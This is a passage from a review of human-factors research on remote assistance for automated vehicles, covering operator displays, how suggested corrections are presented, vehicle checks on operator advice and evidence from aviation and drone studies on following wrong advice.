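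On average, participants took about 6 to 8 s to accept a request and 29 to 54 s to resolve it. Clearing the vehicle to drive through the puddle took 33 s after acceptance, even when they had nothing else to do. The previous section's allowance of 8 to 15 s for a remote assistant to answer a yes-or-no question therefore looks optimistic for a workplace with seven screens. Some of the difference comes from the number of interface steps and the length of the video clips, and participants knew that passengers' safety depended on careful checking.

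Participants rated their situation awareness lower when they also had to remember a sequence of digits. In the puddle scene, the harder version of this memory task reduced the average from 7.8 to 5.9 on a scale from −5 to 13. Participants rated the workplace as easy to use, but they all had the same display, so we can't tell from the study which of the display's contents helped.

### What the vehicle has detected

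The puddle shows why an operator needs to know what the vehicle has classified as an obstacle. If the message reports only an obstacle, she may search the image for an object that isn't there. Marking the patch of road on the display lets her see that it is a reflection and clear the vehicle to continue. In a later experiment by Graf, participants named a highlighted obstacle as one of the most helpful parts of the display.

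This leaves the problems that the vehicle hasn't detected. *Determining the Importance of Real-Time Visual Information for the Remote Supervision* (Panfilov, 2017) found that people caught few faults by watching live video. Seventeen participants at the University of Manitoba supervised a simulated farm sprayer, using either indicators alone or indicators and four camera views. They looked for faults such as clogged nozzles, the wrong speed or a drift off the path.

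Participants answered correctly 93.3% of the time with the indicators alone and 84.2% with video added, probably because the second screen divided their attention. To simulate a failed sensor, Panfilov showed some faults only on video, and participants caught 14.7% of them. They noticed about a third of these clogged nozzles but none of the drifts off the path. When the nozzle indicator signaled a clog by changing from a green circle to a red square, they caught at least 96% of the clogs, with or without video.

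A sprayer in a field has a short list of known faults, and a sensor can measure each of them. Requests from road vehicles are often about things no sensor can measure, such as a police officer's hand signals, so a remote assistant needs video. The result is more worrying for remote monitors, because if people miss most faults that appear only on video, a remote monitor is a weak safeguard against whatever the vehicle has missed. Of Panfilov's participants, 82% wanted video on demand instead of all the time, which would suit a remote assistant who connects to a vehicle only when it sends a request.

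### "How" and "why" messages

*Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2015) compared spoken messages in a driving simulator, where participants drove a car that could brake by itself. A "how" message described the action ("The car is braking"), while a "why" message gave the reason ("Obstacle ahead"). Drivers who heard only "how" messages drove poorly. Drivers preferred "why" messages and drove better with them. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings.

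A driver can feel the car braking, so a "how" message takes up her attention and gives her little new information, whereas she may not know about the obstacle. A remote assistant can't feel the braking, but she can see it from a speed reading, and the vehicle has usually stopped by the time she connects. She therefore has even less use for a description of what the vehicle has just done. She does need to know what it will do next, but the only upcoming action that Koo and colleagues' "how" messages covered was imminent braking.

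The experiment involved people in a moving car who were doing part of the driving themselves, so it is indirect evidence for remote centres.

### A reason, a timer and a coloured border

Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, tested written reasons on people acting as remote monitors. Twenty-four participants watched simulated vehicles driving around Coventry on a 50-inch screen. Each participant supervised fleets of three, five, seven and nine vehicles, for 15 minutes per fleet. They had to spot any stuck vehicle and assign it to a separate, hypothetical remote operator.

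Each vehicle had a forward video view, a text giving the reason for any stop, a timer showing how long it had been stationary, and a coloured border. According to the instructions, green meant that the vehicle had not stopped, amber that it had stopped, probably temporarily, and red that it might not be able to move again. The border was designed to turn amber once a vehicle had been stationary for 10 s.

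The text also indicated whether the vehicle needed help. "Stopped At Traffic Lights" meant that it didn't, while "Assistance Needed" after the reason was a request. An intermediate version read "Possible Assistance Needed". Participants intervened 92% of the time when a vehicle requested it and held back 94% of the time when it didn't.

Bogg and Birrell report no false requests, so a participant who ignored the video and obeyed the text would have scored 100% on both measures. Their result therefore can't show whether participants used good judgement or deferred to the text. To test this, they would have needed to make some requests wrong, for example by having a vehicle report an accident while its camera showed an ordinary queue at a red light.

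The stops where vehicles didn't request help were a slightly better test. Some of these were meant to prompt an intervention, such as when a vehicle stayed put after the light had turned green or stopped without giving a reason. However, the 94% combines these cases with ordinary stops, so it doesn't measure how often participants intervened when a vehicle needed help but hadn't requested it.

Bogg and Birrell withheld the amber alert from one vehicle during its last event in each trial. The vehicle's border didn't change, even though it was stationary for much longer than 10 s. Participants intervened more often both when the vehicle needed help and when it didn't, and both increases were statistically significant. Bogg and Birrell had expected participants to miss more vehicles that needed help.

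Bogg and Birrell's explanation is that people dislike unfinished events and would rather act than wait. On this view, the amber border had reassured participants that the vehicle was aware of its situation. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and a simpler explanation is possible. If the border stayed green, as the design implies, it was marking a stationary vehicle as moving while the timer beside it was running. Participants may reasonably have concluded that something was broken. Fatigue or practice may also have contributed, because the withheld alert always came at the end of a trial.

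The amber border reduced both necessary and unnecessary interventions. A remote monitor who learns that amber usually means "nothing to worry about" will sometimes fail to help a stuck vehicle.

Bogg and Birrell recommend that vehicles confirm when they are performing as expected and send no message when they are unsure. Sending no message seems unwise, because an operator can't distinguish deliberate silence from a dropped connection or from a vehicle that has failed to detect its own problem. She can read "Stopped, cause unknown" in about a second and learn where to look.

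### How long it has waited

Many participants liked the timer, and it may have influenced them more than it should have. Bogg and Birrell found a correlation of 0.83 between the length of a stop and the likelihood of an intervention. Some of that may have been sound judgement, since the stops designed to prompt an intervention averaged 51 s, compared with about 20 s for all stops. But participants also tended to intervene in longer stops when no help was needed. Those stops averaged 19 s overall, but 30 s when participants intervened.

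Fifty-four percent of the unnecessary interventions were for vehicles picking up or dropping off passengers, which took 45 s on average. Participants couldn't see whether anyone was getting in or out. One explained that as time passed without further information, a deliberate stop began to look like a malfunction.

A timer is therefore hard to interpret unless the operator knows roughly how long the stop should take. Forty-five seconds is normal for a passenger with a suitcase but long for a wait at a green light. The display could show the expected duration beside the elapsed time, or report progress, such as a door closing. Participants made similar suggestions, asking for cabin video or more messages about passengers' movements.

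Waiting time also helps a remote assistant with several open requests decide which to answer first, but it shouldn't be the only criterion. A car that has waited 20 s in a live lane should usually come before one that has waited two minutes in a parking bay.

### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) groups the information a machine can give its operator into three levels. Level 1 is what the machine is doing and plans to do. Level 2 is why, including the constraints it has taken into account. Level 3 is what it predicts will happen, with its uncertainty. Each level is meant to support one of the three parts of situation awareness.

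If a car has stopped behind a delivery van, the Level 1 display would show that the car is waiting and plans to pass on the left. Level 2 would add that the van has its hazard lights on and that the other lane is clear. Level 3 would add where the car plans to rejoin its lane, and that it can't detect whether anyone is standing in front of the van. That last item is the most likely to change the operator's answer, but this scheme shows it only at the highest level.

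*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the levels on people directing a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles on simulated military missions. For every mission, a software agent recommended a first and a second plan. In each block of eight missions, its first choice was wrong three times because it hadn't taken into account outside information, such as the commander's intentions. To do well, participants had to reject the agent's advice when it was wrong, and the Coventry experiment didn't test whether people could do this.

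As the level of transparency rose, participants made better choices and trusted the agent more, with no increase in workload or response time. This is the most encouraging result for showing operators more. However, the levels were cumulative, and the top one added predictions and uncertainty together, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them helped. Participants were also comparing two complete mission plans, which is closer to what a remote assistant does with a stopped vehicle than to what a safety driver does with a few seconds to act.

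Koen van de Merwe and colleagues tested similar ideas with licensed ship navigators, who judged simulated traffic situations in which an automated system was responsible for avoiding collisions. The navigators had better situation awareness when the display showed more of the system's analysis. Encounters between ships usually develop over minutes, so navigators have time to study such a display. A remote assistant helping a stopped car may also have time.

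*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2024), by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, reviews 17 experiments from several safety-critical fields. Transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload when people were responding to a machine's proposals or supervising it. But the results varied with the task, the type of machine and how well the designers had built the extra information into the main display. Display design matters in a remote workplace with several screens because an explanation on one monitor may draw the operator's eyes away from the video on another.

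### How certain it is

Most road evidence on uncertainty displays comes from driving simulators. In *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013), 59 drivers travelled through snow in an automated car. One group saw a continuous display of how well the car could cope. These drivers trusted the car less than the others and took control faster when necessary, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They seem to have used the display to decide when they needed to pay attention.

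Showing the driver how certain the car is helps only if the car makes fewer mistakes when it reports high certainty than when it reports low certainty. A driver who looks away because the car reports high certainty will be poorly prepared to take over if the car is wrong. Designers can use driving records to compare the error rates before they show the number to anyone.

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, showed uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat with a number while drivers worked on a visual search task. The display made takeovers safer but increased workload and interfered with the search task. Drivers had to keep glancing at it, which takes time even when nothing is wrong.

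It is less clear what a remote assistant would do with a certainty score. If a vehicle sends requests only when its certainty falls below a threshold, she already knows from the request that certainty is low, and the score would add little. The score would be more informative at a company such as Waymo, whose vehicles also send requests when the system could proceed with confidence. It could also help a remote monitor choose which of several vehicles to look at first.

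In most cases, showing what the vehicle is uncertain about is probably more useful than showing how uncertain it is. "Can't tell whether the cones close the left lane" directs the remote assistant to one part of the image, whereas "62% certain" gives her nothing to check. Graf designed a display for this purpose that highlights the areas of the scene responsible for the request.

### How old the information is

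The experts consulted by Wolf and Diermeyer rated latency 1.50 out of 2 for the period when a remote assistant is guiding the vehicle. Thirty-six other people who tried the resulting display as a click-through prototype rated latency 1.00. The experts' rating is the better guide, because the prototype used still photographs and had no connection to a real vehicle, so a delay could not have affected these participants.

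The text of a request can be much older than the network delay alone would make it. In the study by Schrank and colleagues, participants needed about 7 s to accept the puddle request and another 33 s to resolve it, so a reason written when the vehicle sent the request would have been about 40 s old when the vehicle received the answer.

Neither Graf and Hussmann's 80 requirements nor the 57 elements in the Munich study include the age of the assessment. A message could give the time of the last check, but the operator would have to work out whether the assessment still applies. It would be better for the vehicle to update the reason as the scene changes and to withdraw the request if the problem disappears. This matters especially where the vehicle often resolves a request before anyone answers, as Waymo reports. If the vehicle can't update the text, for example because the connection has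 dropped, the display should prominently show the age of the last update so that the operator doesn't mistake an old scene for the current one.

### What a fuller display costs

Graf measured the trade-off directly. His display for people taking over a vehicle remotely showed an all-round view, highlighted obstacles, the predicted paths of other road users, a map, and details of the request. Eighteen participants looked at recorded driving scenes with and without the display, touched a button when they felt they understood the situation well enough to take control, and then answered questions about the scene.

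With the display, participants answered 51% of the questions correctly, up from 31%, but they took 35 s instead of 17 s to press the button. Their reported workload was about the same. At 35 mph, a car would travel about 280 m in the extra 18 s, which rules out such a display for most requests from moving vehicles. A car that has stopped out of traffic can usually wait that long.

The better scores may partly reflect the longer viewing time. Participants who took longer tended to score higher, by about 5 percentage points for every 10 s. If that relationship is causal, the extra time would account for about 9 of the 20 points gained, and the content of the display could account for the rest. Participants had no time limit, so they may also have looked for longer than they needed to.

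They found the map too prominent and of little help with the task. They wanted to know how dangerous the situation was and what the vehicle had been doing before the request. A remote operator lacks this history, and a few seconds of recorded video might provide some of it more quickly than text.

There is weak evidence that removing information saves time. Wolf and Diermeyer compared a fixed display with one that showed fewer elements while the vehicle was driving itself. Participants completed the task in 64.8 s on average with the reduced display and 76.7 s with the fixed one. However, they always used the reduced display second, in the same scene, so they may have learned what to do. A third of them didn't notice a difference between the two.

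A two-stage display avoids some of the trade-off. For a remote assistant, the first stage could show the reason for the request, a mark on the video indicating what it refers to, and what the vehicle will do if she doesn't reply. She could open the technical state, the map and the rest of the vehicle's reasoning with one click when the vehicle can safely wait while she reads.

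## How to put a suggested correction to the operator

The form of the car's message determines how much the operator has to work out and which mistakes she is likely to make. Suppose a car has stopped behind a delivery van that is blocking its lane on a two-way street. The only way past crosses a solid centre line, and the car's software can't determine whether the van is parked or about to move off. The car can send the operator a factual question, one plan to approve, a menu of plans, or a view of the road on which she draws a path. If the car were still moving, with a safety driver on board, it could instead prompt the driver to steer or brake.

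| Form | Example | What the operator must know | How an error enters | If nobody replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | "Is the van parked?" | Whether the van will stay where it is | She misreads the scene, or the question leaves out something important, such as a person unloading | The car waits and keeps watching the van |
| One plan to approve | "Pass on the left, crossing the solid line?" | Whether every part of the manoeuvre is safe and lawful | She approves a plausible plan without finding its flaw | The car stays where it is |
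| Menu of plans | "Pass on the left, wait, or turn back?" | How the plans differ, and whether any of them is good | The right plan is missing, and she picks the best of the rest | The car carries out none of them, not even the first on the list |
| Drawn path | "Draw a way past the van" | How wide the gap is, how the car turns, and where it can rejoin its lane | Her line is imprecise, or crosses something she can't see | The car ignores any unfinished path and stays where it is |
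| Direct instruction | "Brake" or "Steer left" | What is around the car and how it will respond | She obeys before looking, or acts too late | The car has to be braking already |

A direct instruction suits only an operator whose hands are near the controls. Researchers call a display that gives instructions a command display, whereas a status display shows the situation and lets the operator choose what to do. "Brake" takes almost no time to read, but it gives the safety driver nothing to check. It is also odd to tell a person to brake, because a system sure enough to give that instruction can usually brake sooner itself. An instruction makes more sense when the car can't carry out the action, for example because its automatic steering has failed and only the safety driver can steer around the van.

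A remote assistant has no pedals or steering wheel, so her vehicle has to use one of the other forms.

### A question or a drawing

When the operator only answers a factual question, the vehicle does all the planning. In the Karlsruhe experiment, Nick and colleagues compared this approach with two ways of drawing a path. Participants labelled the obstacle as "free", "static object" or "dynamic object", drew a path around it with a pen, or tapped a series of waypoints for the vehicle to follow.

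Labelling took 28 s on average, drawing 34 s and waypoints 36 s, but with only 18 participants these differences were not statistically significant. Workload was significantly lower with labelling (5.0 on a scale from 1 to 21) than with drawing (6.9) or waypoints (6.2). Labelling times also varied about half as much, with a standard deviation of 6.8 s, compared with 13.5 s for drawing and 14.8 s for waypoints. If that held in a larger group, the main benefit of asking a question would be fewer very slow replies.

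The experiment measured times, eye movements and opinions, so it doesn't show which form led to the most correct replies. Even a correct reply may not be enough, because an operator can correctly confirm that the van is parked while the car plans a path through the spot where the driver is about to step down with a parcel. The question also helps only if the car can then plan its own way past the van.

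### One plan to approve

Motional and May Mobility both use this form. According to Motional's letter, its staff may also direct a car to move or to stop safely at an emergency scene. German law also favours this form by requiring the vehicle to propose manoeuvres.

Approval is quick because the operator only has to press one button, but the company can't tell from the button press what she considered. A yes to "Pass on the left, crossing the solid line?" covers at least four judgements: that the van is parked, that the car may cross the line here, that the oncoming lane is clear, and that there is room to pull in again. She may have looked carefully at the oncoming traffic, which the car can monitor better than she can, and hardly glanced at the van.

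A better plan would identify the judgements that the car can't make. With the prompt "Van looks parked. Cross the solid line to pass when clear?", the operator judges whether the van is parked and whether to allow crossing the line, while the car checks for traffic. This matters most at a company such as May Mobility, where the vehicle needs approval because the manoeuvre may go beyond its permitted behaviour. The operator is then authorising an exception and needs to know which limit she is lifting.

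A careless approval may also affect later trips. Motional reports that plans its staff have reviewed can become high-confidence training data for its driving software. If a reviewer approves a flawed plan, the software could learn from it unless someone removes it first.

### A menu of plans

A menu can show the operator alternatives that she might not have thought of. *User Interface for Recommending Remote Assistance Actions* (Winter and Nihalani, 2025), a European patent application by Waymo, describes a screen that draws the vehicle's proposed paths over the view of the road ahead. In its example, another vehicle has broken down in the middle of a junction. Path A goes around it, with 94% confidence and an estimated 15 minutes of extra travel. Path B turns into a side street, with 98% confidence but a time of 25 minutes. The operator selects a path, and the computer sends the vehicle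 instructions based on it.

If the two confidence figures are the chances that each path will work, path A fails three times as often as path B (6% against 2%), even though the figures look almost the same. An operator weighing that difference against a ten-minute delay also needs to know what failure would mean, because blocking an ambulance could be much worse than getting stuck again.

The most useful part of the design is that the operator can correct a mistaken prediction behind the menu. The vehicle in the example may have sent its request because it wrongly predicted that the broken-down vehicle would move. The operator can suppress that prediction, and the software then generates new paths. Similarly, a car that predicts the delivery van will drive off may offer only "wait". The operator could solve the problem by correcting that prediction, but not by choosing from the original menu.

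Winter and Nihalani also describe software that removes paths below a confidence threshold before the operator sees them. This shortens the menu, but a vehicle that has misread the scene may assign low confidence to the path it should take. A visible "none of these" button and a way to reveal the removed paths would help.

The application describes a design that Waymo wants to protect, but it does not prove that Waymo's staff use the screen or that it works. Waymo's letter confirms only that the staff's tasks range from simple checks of whether a car is occupied or clean to suggesting paths around obstacles.

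### The ROADS experiment

*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) compared a menu with two ways of drawing a path. Twenty-three participants guided simulated cars through roadworks on a three-lane road, using a mouse and a single monitor with a view from above. With the menu, they clicked one of up to three paths suggested by the system. With waypoints, they clicked a series of points, and the system joined them up. With free drawing, they dragged the mouse along the route. The car handled its own speed and collision avoidance in all three cases.

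Each participant used every method with one, two, three and four requests arriving at once, for a total of 30 requests. In each trial, the participant had 120 s to get every car through. A car counted as through after 600 m, the first 200 m of which already had a path.

| Measure | Menu | Waypoints | Free drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest inputs per car at the starting zoom | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Usability, 0 to 100 (higher is better) | 82.5 | 65.2 | 58.5 |
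| Workload, 20-point scale (lower is better) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Satisfaction score (lower is better) | −1.20 | −0.52 | −0.01 |

Participants resolved the fewest requests with free drawing, and the gap between it and the other methods grew sharply when there were four requests. Cars spent the least time waiting for attention with the menu, whatever the number of requests. Average workload across the three methods rose from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four.

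The satisfaction scores are easy to misread because lower numbers mean higher satisfaction. According to the paper's abstract, satisfaction was lower with the menu, but by the printed scores the menu was the most satisfying method. According to the discussion, satisfaction was highest with two simultaneous requests, but the printed scores of −0.86 for one request and 0.47 for two indicate higher satisfaction with one.

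Colley and colleagues deliberately left out latency, but including it probably wouldn't have changed the ranking. Even if every input had to wait for a round trip of 0.38 s, based on Motional's average figures, ten inputs would add 3.8 s per car and three would add 1.1 s. An unstable connection could do more harm, particularly while the operator is drawing a line.

A more serious limitation is that the menu always contained at least one workable path. Participants never had to notice that all the suggestions were bad, so the experiment shows only that a menu is easy to use when at least one suggestion is workable. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that real vehicles will sometimes recommend poor paths, so they propose the menu as the default and waypoints as the fallback. For the van, this would mean offering "pass on the left" first and letting the operator place her own waypoints if that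 path runs too close to an open door.

The participants were young (24 on average), played video games for about 13 hours a week and had no experience of remote operation. One asked to be able to drive backwards, although the system had always allowed it. With the menu, reversing required holding down the shift key. An operator under pressure is unlikely to find a fallback she has to remember, so it needs its own button.

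Participants in Karlsruhe, by contrast, rated free drawing significantly more usable than waypoints. But the tasks were quite different, as those participants used a pen on a touchscreen to draw a short path around one obstacle, with one request at a time. To choose between the two methods based on these studies, a company has to consider its own screens and typical requests.

### A vocabulary of commands

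Instead of drawing, an operator can choose a command such as "bypass on the left" and leave the exact path to the car. Tener and Lanir (2024), in *Devising a High-Level Command Language for the Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, developed a set of these commands by interviewing 17 people with experience of remotely operated ground vehicles. They presented the interviewees with problems such as a fallen tree, a police officer redirecting traffic and a passenger who felt ill, and asked which commands would solve each one.

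The answers fell into six groups: communicating with other people, changing the route, controlling the pace, switching to another driving mode, adjusting the cameras, and positioning the car in or between lanes. "Continue" came up 51 times, "reroute" 45, "pull over" 41 and "overtake" or "bypass" 39. The most frequent answer, with 72 mentions, was to take manual control. Many of the participants had spent their careers driving vehicles remotely, so this may partly be habit. But most of the companies that replied to Markey don't allow remote driving, and their staff need some other option when no command fits.

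Tener and Lanir then designed a screen for a fallen tree blocking a one-lane road with unpaved verges. The reason for the request appears in red at the top, above an overhead view of the car. Buttons on the right offer the commands that suit a blocked road, and the other commands are hidden behind a tab. The first button is "bypass from right", the most popular answer from the interviews. This order is questionable because an answer that was popular for one simulated tree may be wrong for a real one, and operators may take the top button for a recommendation. The tab could also keep operators from finding a command they need, as the shift key did in the ROADS experiment.

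Seven of the participants reviewed this screen and two others. Five were reluctant to use "continue" at the fallen tree, and one objected to it as a default. "Progress slowly" caused the most discussion, because it was unclear whether the car would creep forward until told to stop or move a fixed distance. One participant proposed defining it as "move 0.5 metres and stop", and another suggestion was for the car to move only while the operator holds the button down. The fixed distance is safer for remote assistance because, if the connection fails, the car stops after half a metre without having to detect that the operator has released the button.

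Five of the seven preferred to drive the car themselves when joining heavy traffic. One explained that a motorcycle might enter the junction and force a change of plan. This is a reason not to use discrete commands for fast decisions, but it isn't a good argument for remote driving, because a delayed view makes it harder to react to the motorcycle. A car that can't choose its own gap in traffic may need a different route.

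The interviews show which commands experienced people would want. Tener and Lanir didn't measure how well anyone performed with those commands, and they recommend comparing them with remote driving next.

### What the vehicle can check

The companies' claim that the automated driving system will reject unsafe advice is strongest when the advice is a path. The system can check that the reply comes from an authorised person and is still current. It can then test whether the car can steer along the path without hitting anything the sensors detect or anything the system predicts will move into the way. It can repeat this test many times a second while the car is moving. Its data is newer than the operator's picture and covers areas she may not be looking at. If she draws a line through a low bollard she can't see on her screen, the car can still detect it and stop.

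The companies' letters to Markey support this. Motional says its car won't proceed if it detects an object in the planned path, whatever the company's staff suggest. Waymo reports that it validates its system's performance, including the refusal of unsafe paths, in every software release. Tesla's system checks the connection quality and the vehicle's health before it accepts a command. Motional also reports that remote assistance has not contributed to any crash or near miss. The vehicle's check very probably stops many bad paths, but nobody outside the companies can calculate how reliable it is, because they don't disclose how many suggestions their vehicles refuse or how many bad ones get through.

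An answer to a question is harder for the car to check. The car asks whether the van is parked because it can't tell from its own data. If the operator wrongly says yes, the car can still confirm that the oncoming lane is clear, but it has no independent evidence that she is wrong. Zoox states in its letter that its robotaxi wouldn't act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", even if the staff member's information was stale. But the robotaxi can only compare the guidance with its own data, which is incomplete on the point it asked about.

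How much weight the system should give an operator's answer depends on the probabilities it assigned beforehand. Suppose it rates "parked" and "about to move" as equally likely, and operators answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After the answer "parked", it should put the probability that the van is parked at 95%, so its error rate would match the operators' 5%. If it had instead put the probability that the van was about to move at 90%, the same answer should raise the probability of "parked" to only about 68%, which is a good reason to ask a second person. A Waymo vehicle that requests help when it could proceed with confidence could therefore catch some wrong answers, while a vehicle that is completely unsure could not.

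Some answers, such as labelling an object "free", only help if the software stops checking for a collision with that object. In the German study where a vehicle stopped for reflections in a puddle, the remote assistant's clearance would have been useless if the system had kept treating the puddle as an obstacle. But if the label is wrong, the operator has removed the car's protection against hitting that object. The software can limit the damage by applying the label only to that object, checking everything else as usual and having the car cross the spot at walking pace.

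Mistakes about traffic rules are the hardest to catch because there may be nothing to hit. When wrong advice led the Waymo car past the school bus, for example, the lane was empty but closed to traffic. The companies' claim is therefore convincing for a path that runs into something, but much less convincing for an answer about what an object is or what the law allows.

### When the reply is late or never comes

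A suggested correction can expire before the operator has read it. Suppose the car behind the van proposes to pass while the nearest oncoming vehicle is 150 m away and travelling at 30 mph. That vehicle will arrive in about 11 s, so if passing takes 6 s, the operator has about 5 s to approve the plan. The participants in Karlsruhe needed about half a minute to reply. One of Tener and Lanir's reviewers raised the same problem with a command to follow the vehicle ahead, because that vehicle might drive off before the operator gives the command.

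The car should ask the operator questions whose answers will stay valid. A parked van will probably still be there in a minute, and permission to cross the lane line doesn't depend on a particular gap in the traffic. If she approves "pass when the oncoming lane is clear", the car can wait for a gap without asking again.

The car should cancel even this approval if the van moves, if someone steps into the planned path, or if the car has moved since it sent the request. The approval also needs a time limit, in case the scene changes in a way the sensors miss. May Mobility confirms in its letter that its system blocks expired commands, but doesn't give the time limit. If the operator's reply comes too late, the system has to notify her. Otherwise she may turn to the next request believing the car is on its way.

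In the ROADS system, the car began to follow a path as soon as the participant finished drawing it and released the mouse button, and there was no quick way to delete the path and stop the car. A separate "send" button would let the operator check the path before the car follows it, and a "cancel" button would let her withdraw it.

If the operator doesn't reply, the car must not treat the silence as approval. She may be helping another vehicle, or the request may never have reached her. Waymo has a sensible default for collisions. Its system alerts an operator to confirm that one has occurred, but is designed to pull over with or without the confirmation, so the operator's reply only adds information.

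The right default depends on where the car is. If the connection fails, Waymo's cars can continue to a suitable place to pull over, whereas Motional's stop. Waiting behind a delivery van is reasonable for a minute on a quiet street but dangerous on a fast road, so a time-out should trigger a further step. The car could first send the request to a second operator, then move to a safer place if it can do so without help, and finally call for field staff. If the first operator replies after the car has moved, the system should discard the answer and send a new request, because the answer was based on a different scene.

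An operator who can't resolve a request also needs a way to reply. One of Tener and Lanir's reviewers wanted to be able to pass a problem on to someone else. Without that option, an operator who can't tell whether the van is parked has to guess or let the request time out. A "can't tell" button would let the car send the question to a second person straight away.

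## What operators do with right and wrong suggestions

A suggested correction saves the operator from having to think of several things the car could do and compare them. She only has to decide whether the suggestion is good enough. But having to think of alternatives is also her main reason to look closely at the scene. If the car proposes to pass a delivery van whose driver is about to step out, she may notice only that the lane is clear, though she might well have spotted the driver if she had been planning the path herself.

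Aviation researchers have studied this trade-off by comparing status displays with command displays. When ice builds up on an aircraft, a status display might show "Ice on tailplane", while a command display might show "Raise flaps".

### Right and wrong advice about ice

Ice can make either the wing or the tailplane stall, meaning that air no longer flows smoothly over it and it loses much of its lift. The two stalls need roughly opposite responses, so advice for the wrong one can make the problem worse. A pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, but generally recovers from a tailplane stall by pulling back on the controls and raising the flaps.

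In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine. One group had no aid, another had a status display showing where the ice was, and the third had a command display recommending a response. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches: eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The simulator moved, so the pilots could feel the shaking that ice can cause. The aid was right 70% of the time.

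Both displays helped when they were right and did harm when they were wrong. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, report stall rates of 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. These figures don't separate the two displays, but Sarter and Schroeder report that wrong information did more harm with the command display. It also did more harm in icing conditions unfamiliar to the pilots.

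If those rates apply to all the approaches, pilots with an aid stalled about 39% of the time overall (0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%). That is more often than pilots without one, even though the aid was right in most cases.

The same numbers give the minimum reliability the aid needed to reduce errors. Let *N* be the error rate with no aid, *R* the rate with right advice and *W* the rate with wrong advice. The aid reduces errors only if the proportion of its advice that is right exceeds (*W* − *N*)/(*W* − *R*), which here is 59/71, or about 83%. The true threshold may be higher, because pilots who learn that an aid is usually right may check it less, which raises *W*.

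A company could do this calculation for its own operators. Suppose, using invented rates, that operators choose wrongly in 10% of cases when they plan for themselves, 2% when the car's suggestion is right and 60% when it is wrong. The threshold would then be 86%. If 95% of suggestions were right, operators would make errors in 4.9% of cases, about half as many as without suggestions. Three of those 4.9 percentage points would come from following wrong suggestions, so an aid that reduces errors overall can still cause most of the errors that remain.

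The pilots probably followed wrong advice so often because they had little to check it against. Bragg and colleagues also surveyed 386 airline pilots, 93% of whom relied mainly on looking for ice. A pilot can't see the tailplane from the cockpit, and at night may not see much of the wing. People can more easily resist bad advice when they have their own evidence, as in the mission-planning experiment with uncrewed vehicles, where participants had information that the software had left out.

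A remote assistant is somewhere between these two cases. If the car proposes to drive through a gap that looks wide enough on camera, she has no independent way to measure the gap. But if it proposes to follow a lane that a police officer has just closed, she can see the officer and tell that the suggestion is wrong.

Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. No aid is perfectly reliable, so by this standard command displays would hardly ever be justified. Bragg and colleagues offer more useful advice based on the same experiment. They suggest that a command display may be better when the pilot has to respond at once, as in a stall, even if it is sometimes wrong, and that a status display may be better when there is more time or a wrong action would have severe consequences. The experiment had only nine pilots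 in each group, so it supports this general advice better than any exact threshold for choosing between the displays.

### Suggestions that leave a choice

A display can also narrow the options without choosing one. NASA studied this with remote pilots of drones, who can't look out of a window for other aircraft. *NASA UAS Integration Into the NAS Project Detect and Avoid Display Evaluations* (Shively and Fern, 2016) distinguishes three types of display. An informative display shows the hazard, a suggestive one shows a range of manoeuvres that would or would not avoid it, and a directive one recommends a specific manoeuvre.

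The pilots had to stay "well clear" of other aircraft. This margin is about 4,000 ft horizontally and 450 ft vertically, plus an allowance for aircraft closing quickly. Breaching this margin is a serious error but not a collision.

In the first of three simulations, pilots used either a basic display or an advanced one with planning tools and recommended manoeuvres. With the advanced display, they took an average of 34 s from the first alert to send their final manoeuvre. The briefing lists 47.77 s for the basic display, but its averages for the two versions of that display come to 41.77 s, which also fits the overall mean. The advanced display therefore seems to have saved about 8 s, not the 14 s in the summary. Pilots lost separation in about half the encounters with the basic display and a third with the advanced one, but this difference was not statistically significant.

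The second simulation tested the tools separately and together. Pilots took 21 s with information only, 20 s when they could also test headings with an arrow, and 16 s when the display recommended a manoeuvre, with or without the arrow. They lost separation 2.5 times as often with either of the first two displays as with the recommendation and the arrow together. Again, neither result was significant. *The Impact of Integrated Maneuver Guidance Information on UAS Pilots* (Rorie and Fern, 2015), which appears to describe the same simulation, reports only nine pilots, so the experiment could have missed a real difference.

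The third simulation gave the clearest result. In *Piloted “Well Clear” Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance*, Mueller, Santiago and Watza had 16 military drone pilots fly with four displays. Shively and Fern report lower loss rates for what appears to be the same simulation, perhaps because they counted encounters differently, but their results put the displays in the same order.

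| Display | What the pilot saw | Losses of separation, Mueller and colleagues | Losses of separation, Shively and Fern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | Nearby aircraft and alerts | Just under 20% | 9% |
| Arrow | The same, plus an arrow that changed colour as the pilot turned it towards a conflict | About 10% | 4% |
| Single-colour bands | The same alerts, plus yellow bands over every heading and altitude to avoid | 6% | 3% |
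| Graded bands | The same bands, with their appearance showing how serious each conflict was | 4% | 0% |

Both types of band led to significantly fewer losses than information alone. The arrow gave pilots much the same guidance as the graded bands, but they had to turn it to find out which headings were safe, and some may have spent too long searching. A remote assistant would have the same problem if she had to click on each lane to find out whether the car could use it.

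Extra warning time did not make up for missing guidance. When pilots had 70 to 80 s before they would lose separation, they still lost it in 9 of 36 encounters with the information-only display, compared with 8 of 96 with the other three displays. Some pilots chose a manoeuvre that didn't create enough distance, and others avoided the second aircraft but turned back to their route too soon. An operator guiding a car past the van could also move back into the lane too soon, before the car has passed a second van in front of the first.

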